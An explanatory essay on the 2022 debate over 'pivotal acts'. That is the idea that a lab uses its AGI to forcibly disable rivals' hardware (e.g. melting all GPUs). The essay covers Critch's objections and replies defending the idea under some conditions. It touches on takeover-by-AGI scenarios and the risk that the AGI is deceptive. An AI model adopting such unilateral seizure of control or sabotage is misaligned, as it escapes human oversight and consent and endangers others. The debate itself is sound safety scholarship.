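# Pivotal acts or pivotal processes: Andrew Critch's 2022 critique and the replies to it

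## What a pivotal act is and why it was being argued about in 2022

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that improves humanity's long-run prospects enough to turn a losing position into a winning one. The term comes from a small circle of researchers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default and asked what could prevent that. In April and June 2022, Andrew Critch, a mathematician working on AI safety, published two posts against one version of the idea, in which an AI developer uses its own advanced system to shut down every rival by force. Replies continued into the autumn, mostly as comments on LessWrong, a community site for essays on reasoning and AI risk, and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

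### One safe project among many

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what its builders intend without catastrophic side effects. People use the word for anything from good manners in a chatbot to a perfect grasp of human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the idea of a pivotal act, meant something much less ambitious than a perfect grasp of human values. In June 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that completed its task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the field was not on course to achieve even that.

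In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) laid out the danger from AGI as two premises and accepted both, so they were common ground when the argument started. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. The second is that if the first group to build AGI builds it safely but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one later. Critch asked for a single change to the wording of the second premise. Its proponents spoke of the first group "allowing" the other projects to continue, and he wanted to speak of the world allowing it.

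Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. Its entry *Pivotal act* defines the term and illustrates the problem with a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good outcomes and black aces are disasters. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it, and no number of harmless cards makes the next one safer. A card that shifted the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would count as pivotal even though the game continued. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but would not count. In this analogy, a laboratory that builds a safe AGI but leaves everyone else's research unchanged has only dealt another harmless card.

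The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, used the term "acute risk period" for the time during which some project could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what the best long-run future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period in which to work that out. Decisions made in a hurry, under threat of extinction, are likely to be bad and may be irreversible. Humanity therefore has to end the acute risk period before it settles on a long-run future.

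In the same document, MIRI wrote that it expected ending the period to require a new technology, and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The AGI should have only the capabilities those tasks required, since every further capability would make alignment harder. Some readers took this for MIRI's own business plan. A follow-up, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that the sequence described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build AGI. Still, in that sequence, whoever has the first aligned AGI takes the decisive step, and Critch later disputed that part.

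### The definition, and a second meaning

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their opposite is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes a large negative difference over the same span. Researchers at first used "pivotal" for both kinds of event, but this left them without a clear word for the good ones alone. By late 2021, according to the entry, they were reserving the term for good events that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely.

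That sentence doesn't mention force, companies or AI. The entry's candidates include a way to make the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than any unenhanced person. Another is an AGI of limited scope that produces whole-brain emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think as those people do) and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's. A third is an AGI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Only the third looks much like an attack on other people's projects, and the entry does not say how the AGI would do it.

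Arbital also marks the phrase as a guarded term, meaning that people are asked not to stretch it, because they tend to exaggerate the importance of their favourite projects. People stretched its meaning anyway. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Arnold (2022) recalled that the term had been written up in 2015, that he only began to hear it discussed in 2020, and that it spread rapidly after MIRI released a set of conversations in late 2021. He thought most people had picked it up from context and never read the article.

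People often understood the term "pivotal act" more narrowly than Arbital defined it. Critch criticized the version in which an AGI developer uses its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. That is a pivotal act in the forcible sense, while a pivotal act in the strict sense is anything that meets Arbital's billion-year test. An act could meet that test without force, and a forcible shutdown that gained only a few years, with no plan for using them, would fail it.

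### The conversations of late 2021

MIRI released those conversations after its leadership announced, in December 2020, that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". According to MIRI (2024), over the next two years the organisation looked for more promising plans, talked with other people working on AI risk, and wrote up background views that it had mostly left unpublished. Those views included the idea of a pivotal act. The idea was not new in 2022, but many more people could now read how its proponents used it.

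On 11 November 2021, MIRI (2021) published the first of the new material, a chat from early September between Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous invitees. According to MIRI's index to the conversations, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and success would need some development that his own model of the world did not predict. The first log in the main series followed four days later. It was a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, about how hard alignment is. Much of it concerned pivotal acts, in particular acts that would prevent any future AGI from destroying the world.

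Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. During that time, somebody would have to do something drastic enough to stop the others from destroying the world once they caught up. His example was to have an AGI build self-replicating nanomachines that would melt all the world's GPUs, the processors used to train and run large AI systems. He said in the same message that he did not plan to do this. He had chosen the example to show roughly how much power an adequate act would need and how far outside acceptable politics it would be. He had something else in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not say what it was.

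The example "melt all the GPUs" is short and vivid, and it became better known than the disclaimer. It describes one actor destroying other people's property all over the world, so anyone who learned the term "pivotal act" from context, as Arnold believed most people had, could reasonably conclude that this was what it meant.

### Two warnings for readers

The logs did contain a caution from Rob Bensinger, who edited and posted the series, in a background note to a log published on 29 November 2021. He wrote that readers unfamiliar with ethical injunctions or the unilateralist's curse should probably read up on both, and he recommended an old essay by Yudkowsky.

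An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when you have concluded that it is right. The Alignment Forum's *Ethical Injunctions* gives the example of robbing a bank to donate the money. The essay Bensinger recommended, Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, from 2008, offers an evolutionary reason for such rules. Humans may have evolved to seek power while sincerely believing that they do it for the good of the group. If so, feeling that it would be righteous to take control is weak evidence that it would be, and a person who knows this should adopt a flat rule against cheating to seize power, even when cheating seems to benefit everyone. Yudkowsky did not think the rule applied to every possible mind, because he regarded corruption by power as a biological trait that a well-designed AI would have no reason to share. This exemption does not obviously apply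 to the humans who would be giving an AGI its orders.

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group of well-meaning agents, each able to act alone, to take a harmful step too often, because whoever most overestimates its value takes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge it unwise, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the planet for all of them.

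Their model is simple enough to work through. Let *V* be the true value of some initiative, and let *N* agents each estimate it with an independent random error whose cumulative distribution is *F*. Each agent acts if its own estimate comes out positive. When *V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly sees a benefit is 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

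If *V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50 percent with four agents and about 82 percent with ten. The risk rises entirely because the most optimistic estimate decides, as no agent in the model is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents hold back from acting alone by enough to cancel the effect. They can do this by pooling information, by deferring to a group decision, or by asking what the initiative would be worth given that everyone else has judged it a mistake. In a version of the model where the true value is uncertain, two agents do best if each acts only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. Agents who know about the curse can therefore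 correct for it and still sometimes act independently. A later post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, objects that people often discuss the curse as if it condemned all independent action.

The historical case for the principle is also weaker than the mathematical one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support the principle. They also treat the reverse of the curse as formally the same problem. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, as when every signatory must ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic party decides, and good plans fail too often. A safety plan that any one of many institutions could veto has this reverse problem, while a laboratory that acts alone is subject to the original curse.

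### The people and the order of events

Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and had earlier worked at MIRI. Yudkowsky was a researcher at MIRI, and Bensinger worked there in communications. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, was on the team that runs LessWrong. Jan Kulveit was setting up the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague. All five took the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and they shared forums and much of their vocabulary.

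The main events of 2022 came in this order:

- 19 April: Critch publishes his first post, arguing that the mere intention to carry out a forcible pivotal act does harm.
- Early June: Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It includes the claim that no safe, weak pivotal act exists.
- 7 June: Arnold publishes his post on what the term means. Kulveit and Bensinger argue in the comments over whether it is worth keeping.
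- 17 June: Critch publishes his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which proposes reaching the same safety through separate steps by many institutions. Yudkowsky replies underneath.
- 7 to 15 October: The argument resumes in comments under two posts by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, with links back to Critch's April post.
- 25 October: Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, publishes "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?", a long post that links to Critch's second.

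## April 2022: Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch made three arguments against forcible pivotal acts. Part 1 covers what planning such an act does to an institution that adopts the plan, Part 2 covers the case people make for the plan, and Part 3 covers who ought to be able to stop dangerous AI projects. He suggested that readers who judge a policy by its consequences start with Part 1, that those who judge it by the reasoning behind it start with Part 2, and that both read Part 3 last. The parts rely on different assumptions, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

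### The plan and the people who believed in it

Critch asked his readers to imagine running an institution that wants to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project in the world by force. The institution might intend to build the AGI itself or to find an ally who has one, so the description fits a research nonprofit as well as a company.

Critch used "force" to mean methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. He named four kinds: sabotaging competitors' computer systems, sabotaging their hardware, AI-generated mass media campaigns, and threats. This is a broader meaning than most people would expect. None of the four has to injure anyone, and a media campaign counts even when it aims to get competitors closed down by legal means.

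Critch expected some readers to suspect him of attacking a view nobody held, so he said that he had heard the argument for it from dozens of people and had met at least a dozen who weren't joking. When pressed, the serious ones said that of course laboratories should shut each other down, while others who had talked about melting chip factories said that of course they hadn't meant it. He did not think most effective altruists, or most of the rationality community around LessWrong, held the view. He also wanted people to make fewer jokes about it, because outsiders might take them seriously.

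All of this evidence comes from one well-placed person. By his own account, Critch was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. According to the profile *Andrew Critch* from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, he has worked full-time since spring 2022 as chief executive of a startup, Encultured AI, and about one day a week at Berkeley. He knew the circles where people talked this way, and he talked to the laboratories. But he gave no names and no data beyond those rough counts, and he did not describe any institution that had adopted the plan and suffered for it.

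He also had the impression that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the view, and he said he was relieved that no successful AI research group he talked to found the argument convincing. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if Critch is right that such a plan frightens competitors, a laboratory that had one would have a good reason not to tell him.

### What the plan does to an institution

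Critch begins Part 1 with hiring. A project that plans to eventually attack every competitor has to recruit people who will take, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Such people will tend to distrust neighbouring institutions and struggle to collaborate with them in good faith. Staff at those institutions will then stop wanting to work with the project or support it.

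Growth also causes trouble inside the team. The members of a small team all know each other, so "us against the world" has a clear meaning. As the team grows, many of the staff are strangers to each other, people move to and from other institutions, and it becomes less obvious who "us" is. A new employee who voices an opinion that is ordinary outside the team may sound disloyal. Colleagues start to wonder whether that person will defect from the plan, and the managers end up with a team whose members suspect one another.

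If the project acquired a powerful technology, Critch expected pressure to use it quickly. People who had spent years preparing to make a difference would finally want to make one. They would also reason that competitors, given time, could shut them down or at least prepare a defence. This would make it hard to stop the team from doing something rash that increased the risk of extinction. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, even unbiased agents act alone too often, and a team under this pressure would also be biased toward action.

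Critch returned to the staffing problem in June, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, this time from the employer's side. A chief executive who hires people willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good has to worry about what they might do to his or her own company. One of them could slip out with a thumb drive and try to deploy an AGI against it.

These predictions are plausible, but they depend on how many of the staff know about the plan. If a few leaders kept it to themselves, they could hire ordinary engineers and avoid recruiting for hostility, but they would be deceiving their staff about the purpose of the work. They would still need people willing to carry out the act.

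A short formula helps to show what Critch's claim about intentions amounts to. Let *p* be the probability that the plan ends in a successful act, *B* the benefit of that act, and *C* the harm that comes from holding the plan in the meantime. Adopting the plan is then worth

*pB* − *C*.

Someone who asks only whether the act would be good is considering only *B*. In the comments under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch told one critic that the act "can't come out of a vacuum", and that judging it without counting the consequences of intending it was itself a fallacy. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he said that the side effects alone might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act from happening. In terms of the formula, *C* might exceed *pB*, or *p* might fall close to zero.

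He put no figure on any of these quantities, which matters because *B* is supposed to be the survival of humanity. Unhappy staff and lost partners can't outweigh that, so they matter mainly because they lower *p*. For *C* to be comparable to *pB*, the intention has to raise the risk of extinction itself. The pressure toward rash action would do that, and so would the racing and fear that Critch describes in Part 3. So although he presents hiring first, his case depends mostly on how the plan affects other AGI developers.

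### The inference from two premises

In Part 2, Critch disputes an inference that proponents of a pivotal act drew from two premises he shared with them. The premises are that AGI could cause human extinction and that a safe first AGI will probably not prevent a later unsafe one if other projects continue. The proponents concluded that the first group to build AGI, if it believes it can safely give the AGI instructions, should use it to build the means of destroying other developers' hardware.

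Critch rejected that conclusion but accepted the second premise, which one commenter questioned under the EA Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. The commenter asked why a safe AGI in the lead couldn't protect people while the other projects continued. Such an AGI might help deploy vaccines against new viruses, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, or help rivals reach agreements. The commenter later conceded that this idea had a major limitation, because less cautious projects might overtake a leader that spent time and money on safety.

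Critch rewords that premise so that the *world*, not the first group, allows other projects to continue. This keeps the facts the same but changes who is responsible. In the original wording, the disaster happens because the first group fails to act, so the natural remedy is for that group to act. In the new wording, governments, other companies and everyone else with influence over AI share the failure, and any of them might remedy it.

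Critch thought the argument had left out an option. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, or had not seen why they were worrying, and those outsiders can then help put regulation in place. The company doesn't have to wait until the last minute and do everything by itself with a very powerful AI.

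Critch expected the technology sector to contribute advice and infrastructure for regulation, so he was not proposing to leave it to governments alone. He said there were many viable ways to regulate AI without having one laboratory do all the work or make all the judgment calls. He did not list them, and readers on both forums asked him to.

Critch gave some of the missing detail in 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, where he discussed "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some large-scale effect. Legislators usually pass a requirement only if it looks technically achievable. Companies can easily call a demand unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years away, but this is harder if it is one year away, and harder still if researchers have already published it. Researchers can therefore make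 a future rule possible by working out early how to comply with it. This complements the demonstrations he proposed in 2022, because demonstrating a surprising capability gives officials a reason to want a rule, and a published method lets them defend it as feasible.

In the same essay, Critch expected that developers of powerful AI that reliably served its users would face strong economic, social and political pressure to sell it, and that it would therefore spread fairly widely. He allowed that he might be wrong. If he was right, there may never be a period when one group holds the only aligned AGI, which the plan to destroy other developers' hardware requires. He also doubted that current legal norms could stably manage an economy full of such systems.

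In a companion post, *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, Critch explained why he expected outsiders to listen. He drew on conversations with about 100 people aged 30 or over who had worried about AI risk before it was fashionable. Mainstream intellectuals and institutions had ignored them or scoffed, and at least 30 of those he knew had concluded that such institutions were not worth trusting. Critch thought many of them were making the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining someone's behaviour by fixed character when circumstances explain it better. People who dismissed the risk when AI could do little might respond differently when it could do more. He also thought that this disappointment was producing small groups that were highly adversarial toward the rest of the world. Their members would be the easiest people to recruit for a pivotal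 act project.

Critch's evidence here is again his personal impression, and it bears on whether outsiders will take the risk seriously, not on whether they will then regulate well. Commenters under the post pressed him on this difference.

Critch called the step from the premises to the conclusion a fallacy. He was right that the conclusion does not strictly follow, because the premises describe dangers and the conclusion is about what one group should do about them. The argument needs at least two more claims: that nobody else will stop the other projects in time, and that an attack on their hardware is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. With these added, the argument has no obvious gap, although someone may well doubt the claims.

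But the people making the argument seem to have believed, without saying so, that nobody else would act. Critch paraphrases the serious ones as telling him that laboratories should use force "because otherwise it won't get done". A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* made the same point, saying that the proponents were much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions to act on it, and weren't committing a fallacy. Part 2 therefore exposes and disputes an unstated premise about what governments and other outsiders will do when they see the evidence. Critics responded at once by pointing to dangerous research that governments had seen demonstrated and had not banned.

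### Who should be able to shut AI down

In Part 3, Critch separated two ideas that he thought people were treating as one. Idea A, for "alright", is that humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware quickly and over a wide area for emergencies. His examples were an AGI that had leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. Idea B, for "bad", is that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build those tools.

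Critch agreed with Idea A, so he accepted some coercion, such as disabling an unwilling nation's computers. He thought tools that damage only hardware were much better than explosives or mass brainwashing, which do a lot of other harm. He suspected that well-meaning people arrived at Idea B by seeing the same advantage in a narrow weapon and then giving the job to whoever would have AGI.

Critch did not say which body should hold the tools under Idea A or who would declare an emergency. "Humanity" has no staff or budget to do either, and Yudkowsky replied that the idea sounded obviously impossible in real life. Idea A also needs protection against the fear that Critch attributes to Idea B, since people can fear any institution that can disable their computers. His position makes most sense if the institution holding the tools does not compete in AI and has broad consent for its role.

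Consent does seem to have been Critch's main concern. An earlier version of the post referred to "legitimate" regulatory efforts. One commenter objected that the word didn't distinguish between several complaints, such as that something doesn't work, that it has bad side effects, or that an agency hasn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite feedback so far and rewrote the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

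Critch also treated consent as a matter of degree. Another commenter suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a ruler with unlimited political power would need no technology. Any realistic plan lies in between, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch welcomed the comment and had considered writing a follow-up on the trade-off between doing the most good on one's own and preserving the norms of coordination and consent, and on the plans that achieve the most of one for a given level of the other.

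His most direct objection to Idea B is that invading other people's property to destroy their hardware is dangerous and frightening, whoever does it. Having an AGI do it, or even plan it, adds uncertainty, because the system might be deceptive or misaligned in ways that its developers don't understand. In the argument from Part 2, the first group *believes* that it can safely give its AGI instructions. That belief could be wrong, and testing it with a worldwide attack on AI hardware would be very dangerous.

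### Racing and fear

Critch thought that Idea B would do damage even if nobody ever built the tools. Suppose one company intends to shut down all the others as soon as it has AGI. If it gets there first, the others lose their share of control over the future and the chance to apply their own theories of how to make AI safe. Critch expected companies facing that threat to become more desperate and take more risks.

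Critch described fear as a separate mechanism. When employees change jobs, they take their knowledge of the plan with them. People at other AGI companies then learn that a competitor is willing to invade their property, and they begin to worry about their physical safety, because an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people nearby. This fear can affect even a company that has no wish to control the future. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that competitors would also fear that the plotters might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to carry out a pivotal act first.

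Some theory supports the link between hostility and haste. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. Each team has an incentive to finish first, if necessary by skimping on safety. In the model, more enmity between teams can increase the danger of a disaster, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

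Some invented numbers, in a much cruder model, show how this can happen. Two laboratories are competing. Each values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, and values a safe success by the other at *v*. If both are careful, each wins half the time, and the winner's AI causes a disaster 10 percent of the time. A laboratory that hurries while the other stays careful wins three quarters of the time, but its own AI causes a disaster 30 percent of the time. For one laboratory facing a careful rival, the expected values are

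careful: 0.45 + 0.45*v*

hurried: 0.525 + 0.225*v*.

Care is the better choice whenever *v* is above one third. Two laboratories that expect to live comfortably with each other's success might put *v* at 0.8, and both will be careful. Now suppose each learns that the other plans to destroy its rival's hardware after winning, and *v* falls to 0.1. Each then does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. If both hurry, each still wins half the time, but the chance of a disaster rises from 10 to 30 percent. By their own standards, both are worse off, at 0.385 instead of the 0.495 they would have had if both had been careful.

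Nobody in this example has attacked anyone, so the extra danger comes entirely from what each laboratory expects the other to do. That is why Critch could object to the intention separately from the act. The danger arises only if the laboratories find out about the plan and take it seriously. A plan to use an AGI would frighten nobody if the institution making it had little prospect of ever having one.

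One commenter under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* doubted that the intention would make much difference to racing, because companies already had more than enough reasons to do so. This is consistent with the model, in which a laboratory that starts with *v* below one third, because it wants the profit or the prestige for itself, is already hurrying, so a further threat changes nothing. By Critch's own account, the leading laboratories did not hold the pivotal act view in 2022, so any racing among them then had other causes. He claimed that such plans would make the racing worse, but had no measurements of how much. The commenter added that if the existing race could somehow be stopped, most advocates of a pivotal act would think one much less likely to be necessary.

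## April 2022: The first replies, and whether outsiders would help

Hardly anyone who replied to Critch's first post defended founding a company to attack its rivals. Most replies disputed his alternative, in which influential outsiders see what AI can do and help regulate it. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth pressed this objection hardest on LessWrong, and readers on the EA Forum raised it too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended a pivotal act under narrower conditions.

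### Whether governments would act

One reader commented under the EA Forum copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader argued that people who worry about extinction when most organisations don't gain nothing by declaring that the job belongs to the United Nations if they can't make the United Nations care. People who think it can be persuaded usually dislike unilateral acts already, for the same reasons as Critch, so the two camps disagree mainly about what institutions will do. The reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action does harm. When advocates have little influence over the laboratories they are urging to act, their advocacy may do that harm without making the act more likely.

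Yudkowsky replied to Idea A, Critch's proposal that humanity as a whole should build tools for disabling computer hardware in an emergency. He told Critch to carry it out, and promised to give him credit and change how he spoke of pivotal acts if it worked. Alternatively, Yudkowsky suggested, Critch could start by getting gain-of-function research banned, which "should be vastly simpler". Until Critch succeeded at one of these, Yudkowsky would regard the proposal as a fairytale about what people wouldn't need to do in a brighter world.

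Critch answered that "from outside the universe" he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that he didn't think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, a LessWrong post that sides with Critch on pivotal acts, similarly complains that few people will act on the crisis if pessimists treat it as virtually unsolvable. Both points assume that effort can change the outcome. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could grant that and still object that effort spent on a hopeless plan should go to one that is merely unlikely to work.

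Another reader on LessWrong doubted that new demonstrations would be a turning point, and thought that the existence of humans, evolution and computers had for decades been enough evidence to start acting. Impressive demonstrations might even backfire by making people want more AI, and the reader expected that economic pressure to be orders of magnitude stronger than the pressure to regulate. Someone on the EA Forum was less pessimistic about governments, and suspected that the libertarian background of some of the field's founders had led them to underrate regulation.

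One respondent stated the condition Critch's argument depends on more precisely than Critch had. Suppose an organisation with capabilities close to AGI wants an off-switch imposed on the world's computers. It can try to get a legitimate authority to impose the switch, or it can manufacture its own authority and impose the switch itself. Critch is right unless going through a legitimate authority is so much harder that planning to impose the switch unilaterally is worth the downsides. The respondent added that this condition would hold in some civilisations and not in others. Gain-of-function research came up so often because it seemed to show which kind of civilisation we live in.

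### Gain-of-function research as a test case

Gain of function means any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The controversy is over research that deliberately alters pathogens to understand how they spread and cause disease. Wentworth pointed out that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating this research and plenty of frightening demonstrations, and still had not banned it. He asked Critch how a demonstration from an AI organisation would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI. He also thought the comparison was too favourable to Critch's plan, because people know what a plague looks like, while the central problems in AI are the ones that are hard to notice, and because gain-of-function research has no giant economic incentive behind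 it.

The dispute over gain-of-function research was already ten years old. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), US officials handed the virologist Michael Imperiale drafts of two papers in early 2012. The papers described attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus, potentially so that it could spread among humans. A foreign government considered one draft too risky to post or email. The US officials had funded the work and thought it vital for preparing for a pandemic, but some scientists feared that it might start one. The US government would therefore have to restrict research it had funded, and a government that wants AI for its own purposes is in much the same position. In 2014 the United States temporarily stopped federal funding for such research, but only for three types of pathogen.

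In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that called for new policies on gain-of-function research. Reason (2025) reported that by mid-September the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy had missed its deadline to produce them. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told the magazine that he saw no practical reason for the delay. With the policies still missing, Wentworth's 2022 description of the world remained accurate. The order is some evidence that concern about a dangerous technology can reach the top of a government, but it came thirteen years after the meeting in Bethesda and five years after the start of a pandemic whose disputed origins had polarised the subject.

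It is less clear that the case predicts anything about AI. One reader of Critch's post argued that gain-of-function research threatens individual people much more than it threatens states, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states try to preserve themselves. In a later LessWrong discussion of Wentworth's question, a commenter added that COVID-19 was terrible for people but mostly left governments relatively stronger, and expected governments to react to AI, though not necessarily in a helpful way. Another thought the US restrictions on selling AI chips to China had already put AI in a different class.

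In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes wanted a single account that explained why governments were funding gain-of-function research and also predicted a helpful response to AGI. He suggested two. Hardly anyone near government might be working to defund the research, while many people would work on AI, but that difference would itself need explaining. Or outcomes might depend on who happens to hold which office, in which case, he said, people should collect more examples and estimate a base rate. Another commenter agreed that one analogy could not support much confidence unless somebody had checked others or shown why this one mattered most. A sceptic offered a discouraging example, arguing that biotechnology had slowed down as much as AI would need to only because eugenics became taboo after the Second World War, which meant the restraint had followed enormous loss of life.

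In a comment under Critch's post headed *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a reader proposed campaigning for a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for AI bans. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least run into the obstacles that an AI campaign would meet. Failure would also do less harm than a clumsy attempt to regulate AI, which could turn the industry against regulation and give one political party a reputation as the anti-AI party. The other party might then oppose whatever it proposed. The reader vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity specialists saw easier ways to make progress. A follow-up comment suggested that these specialists had not been counting the value of practice for AI, which might be worth more than the reduction in biological risk.

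Wentworth later wrote that, given the past year, he should lose some credit for his comment as a forecast, though not necessarily much. He said the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but there was still no ban and he didn't expect one.

### How much more likely success is alone

Wentworth's second argument did not depend on pathogens. He accepted that regulation might be very hard and that planning a unilateral act might still be harmful. But he argued that anyone who prefers joint action has to claim either that a unilateral act is so bad that avoiding it justifies a much higher chance of extinction, or that aiming for one would not reduce that chance much more than aiming for joint action would. He assumed that most opponents meant the second, and complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of unilateral action without comparing it to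 joint action.

Critch replied that Wentworth was still ignoring the fear and panic that the intention would cause in other laboratories. Wentworth said he had included them. He estimated that, even after other players reacted, aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", and that this outweighed everything else.

A ratio between two chances of success is not enough to settle the matter, because the plan can also destroy chances of survival that humanity already had. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives if nobody plans a forcible act. Let *h* be the share of that chance which the plan destroys by frightening rivals and hurrying everyone. Let *p* be the chance that the plan rescues a world that would otherwise have been lost. The plan raises the overall chance of survival only if

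*p* > *hs*.

Suppose *p* is 1 percent and *h* is 10 percent. If humanity started with a 1 percent chance, the plan would remove 0.1 percentage points and add 1. If humanity started with a 50 percent chance, the plan would remove 5 points and add 1. The side effects Critch describes therefore matter little to someone who thinks the world is almost certainly lost, and a great deal to someone who doesn't. Pessimism about governments alone doesn't make *s* small, because alignment might turn out to be easy or AGI might arrive slowly.

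The value of *p* was also in dispute. One reader asked what the successful team was supposed to do after melting the GPUs, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent that, the team's AI would have to be able to defeat every army, and the team would then have to govern or control the existing governments. Building an AGI that could do all this safely seemed to the reader almost as hard as building a fully aligned one, whereas a pivotal act was supposed to be attractive because it needed only a limited AI with limited alignment.

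The person who answered conceded that melting the GPUs once would not be a pivotal act, because people would also have to be stopped from making new ones. They offered two sketches, neither meant as a realistic proposal: effective propaganda that did not anger governments, and nanomachines that destroyed GPUs, resisted eradication and did little else. The reader counted the propaganda as another form of world government and expected engineers to find designs that the nanomachines would not recognise as GPUs. Someone else mentioned uploading well-intentioned people and letting them think for a thousand subjective years. The reader found this more promising, but suspected that an AI able to do the neuroscience would have to be quite general.

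This exchange weakened Wentworth's estimate more than Critch's reply had. If nobody can describe an act that a limited AI could carry out with lasting effect, it's hard to be confident that acting alone is hundreds of times more likely to work. The reader allowed that MIRI might have a good plan that it was keeping secret for safety but, as an outsider, gave some probability to MIRI deluding itself.

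### A laboratory that already has the chance

Alexander agreed that it was not necessarily a good idea to found what he called the "Let's Commit A Pivotal Act AI Company". He asked what should happen if a team finds itself able to build an AI that could destroy all competing projects. He thought this would happen in only a small and unusual fraction of possible futures, but a team in that position would have learned three things that each make waiting more dangerous. AGI would be at hand, with other teams probably close behind, progress would have been fast, and regulation would have proved insufficient, because it had not stopped this team.

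So he suggested a norm that a good person who cares about the world and stumbles into such an AI should take the opportunity. He did not expect this to speed up a race, because people who want to seize power can do so whatever the norms are, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to get there first. He admitted that "good" and "bad" were simplistic terms but didn't think more moral detail would change the calculation.

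One respondent questioned how much the team would have learned, arguing that a careful reasoner should have reached Alexander's conclusions long before the AI existed. The AI also might not need extraordinary powers. It could spend a month finding bugs in Linux and in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, and then write a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. That would not show that progress had been especially fast. The respondent also described regulation as basically non-existent.

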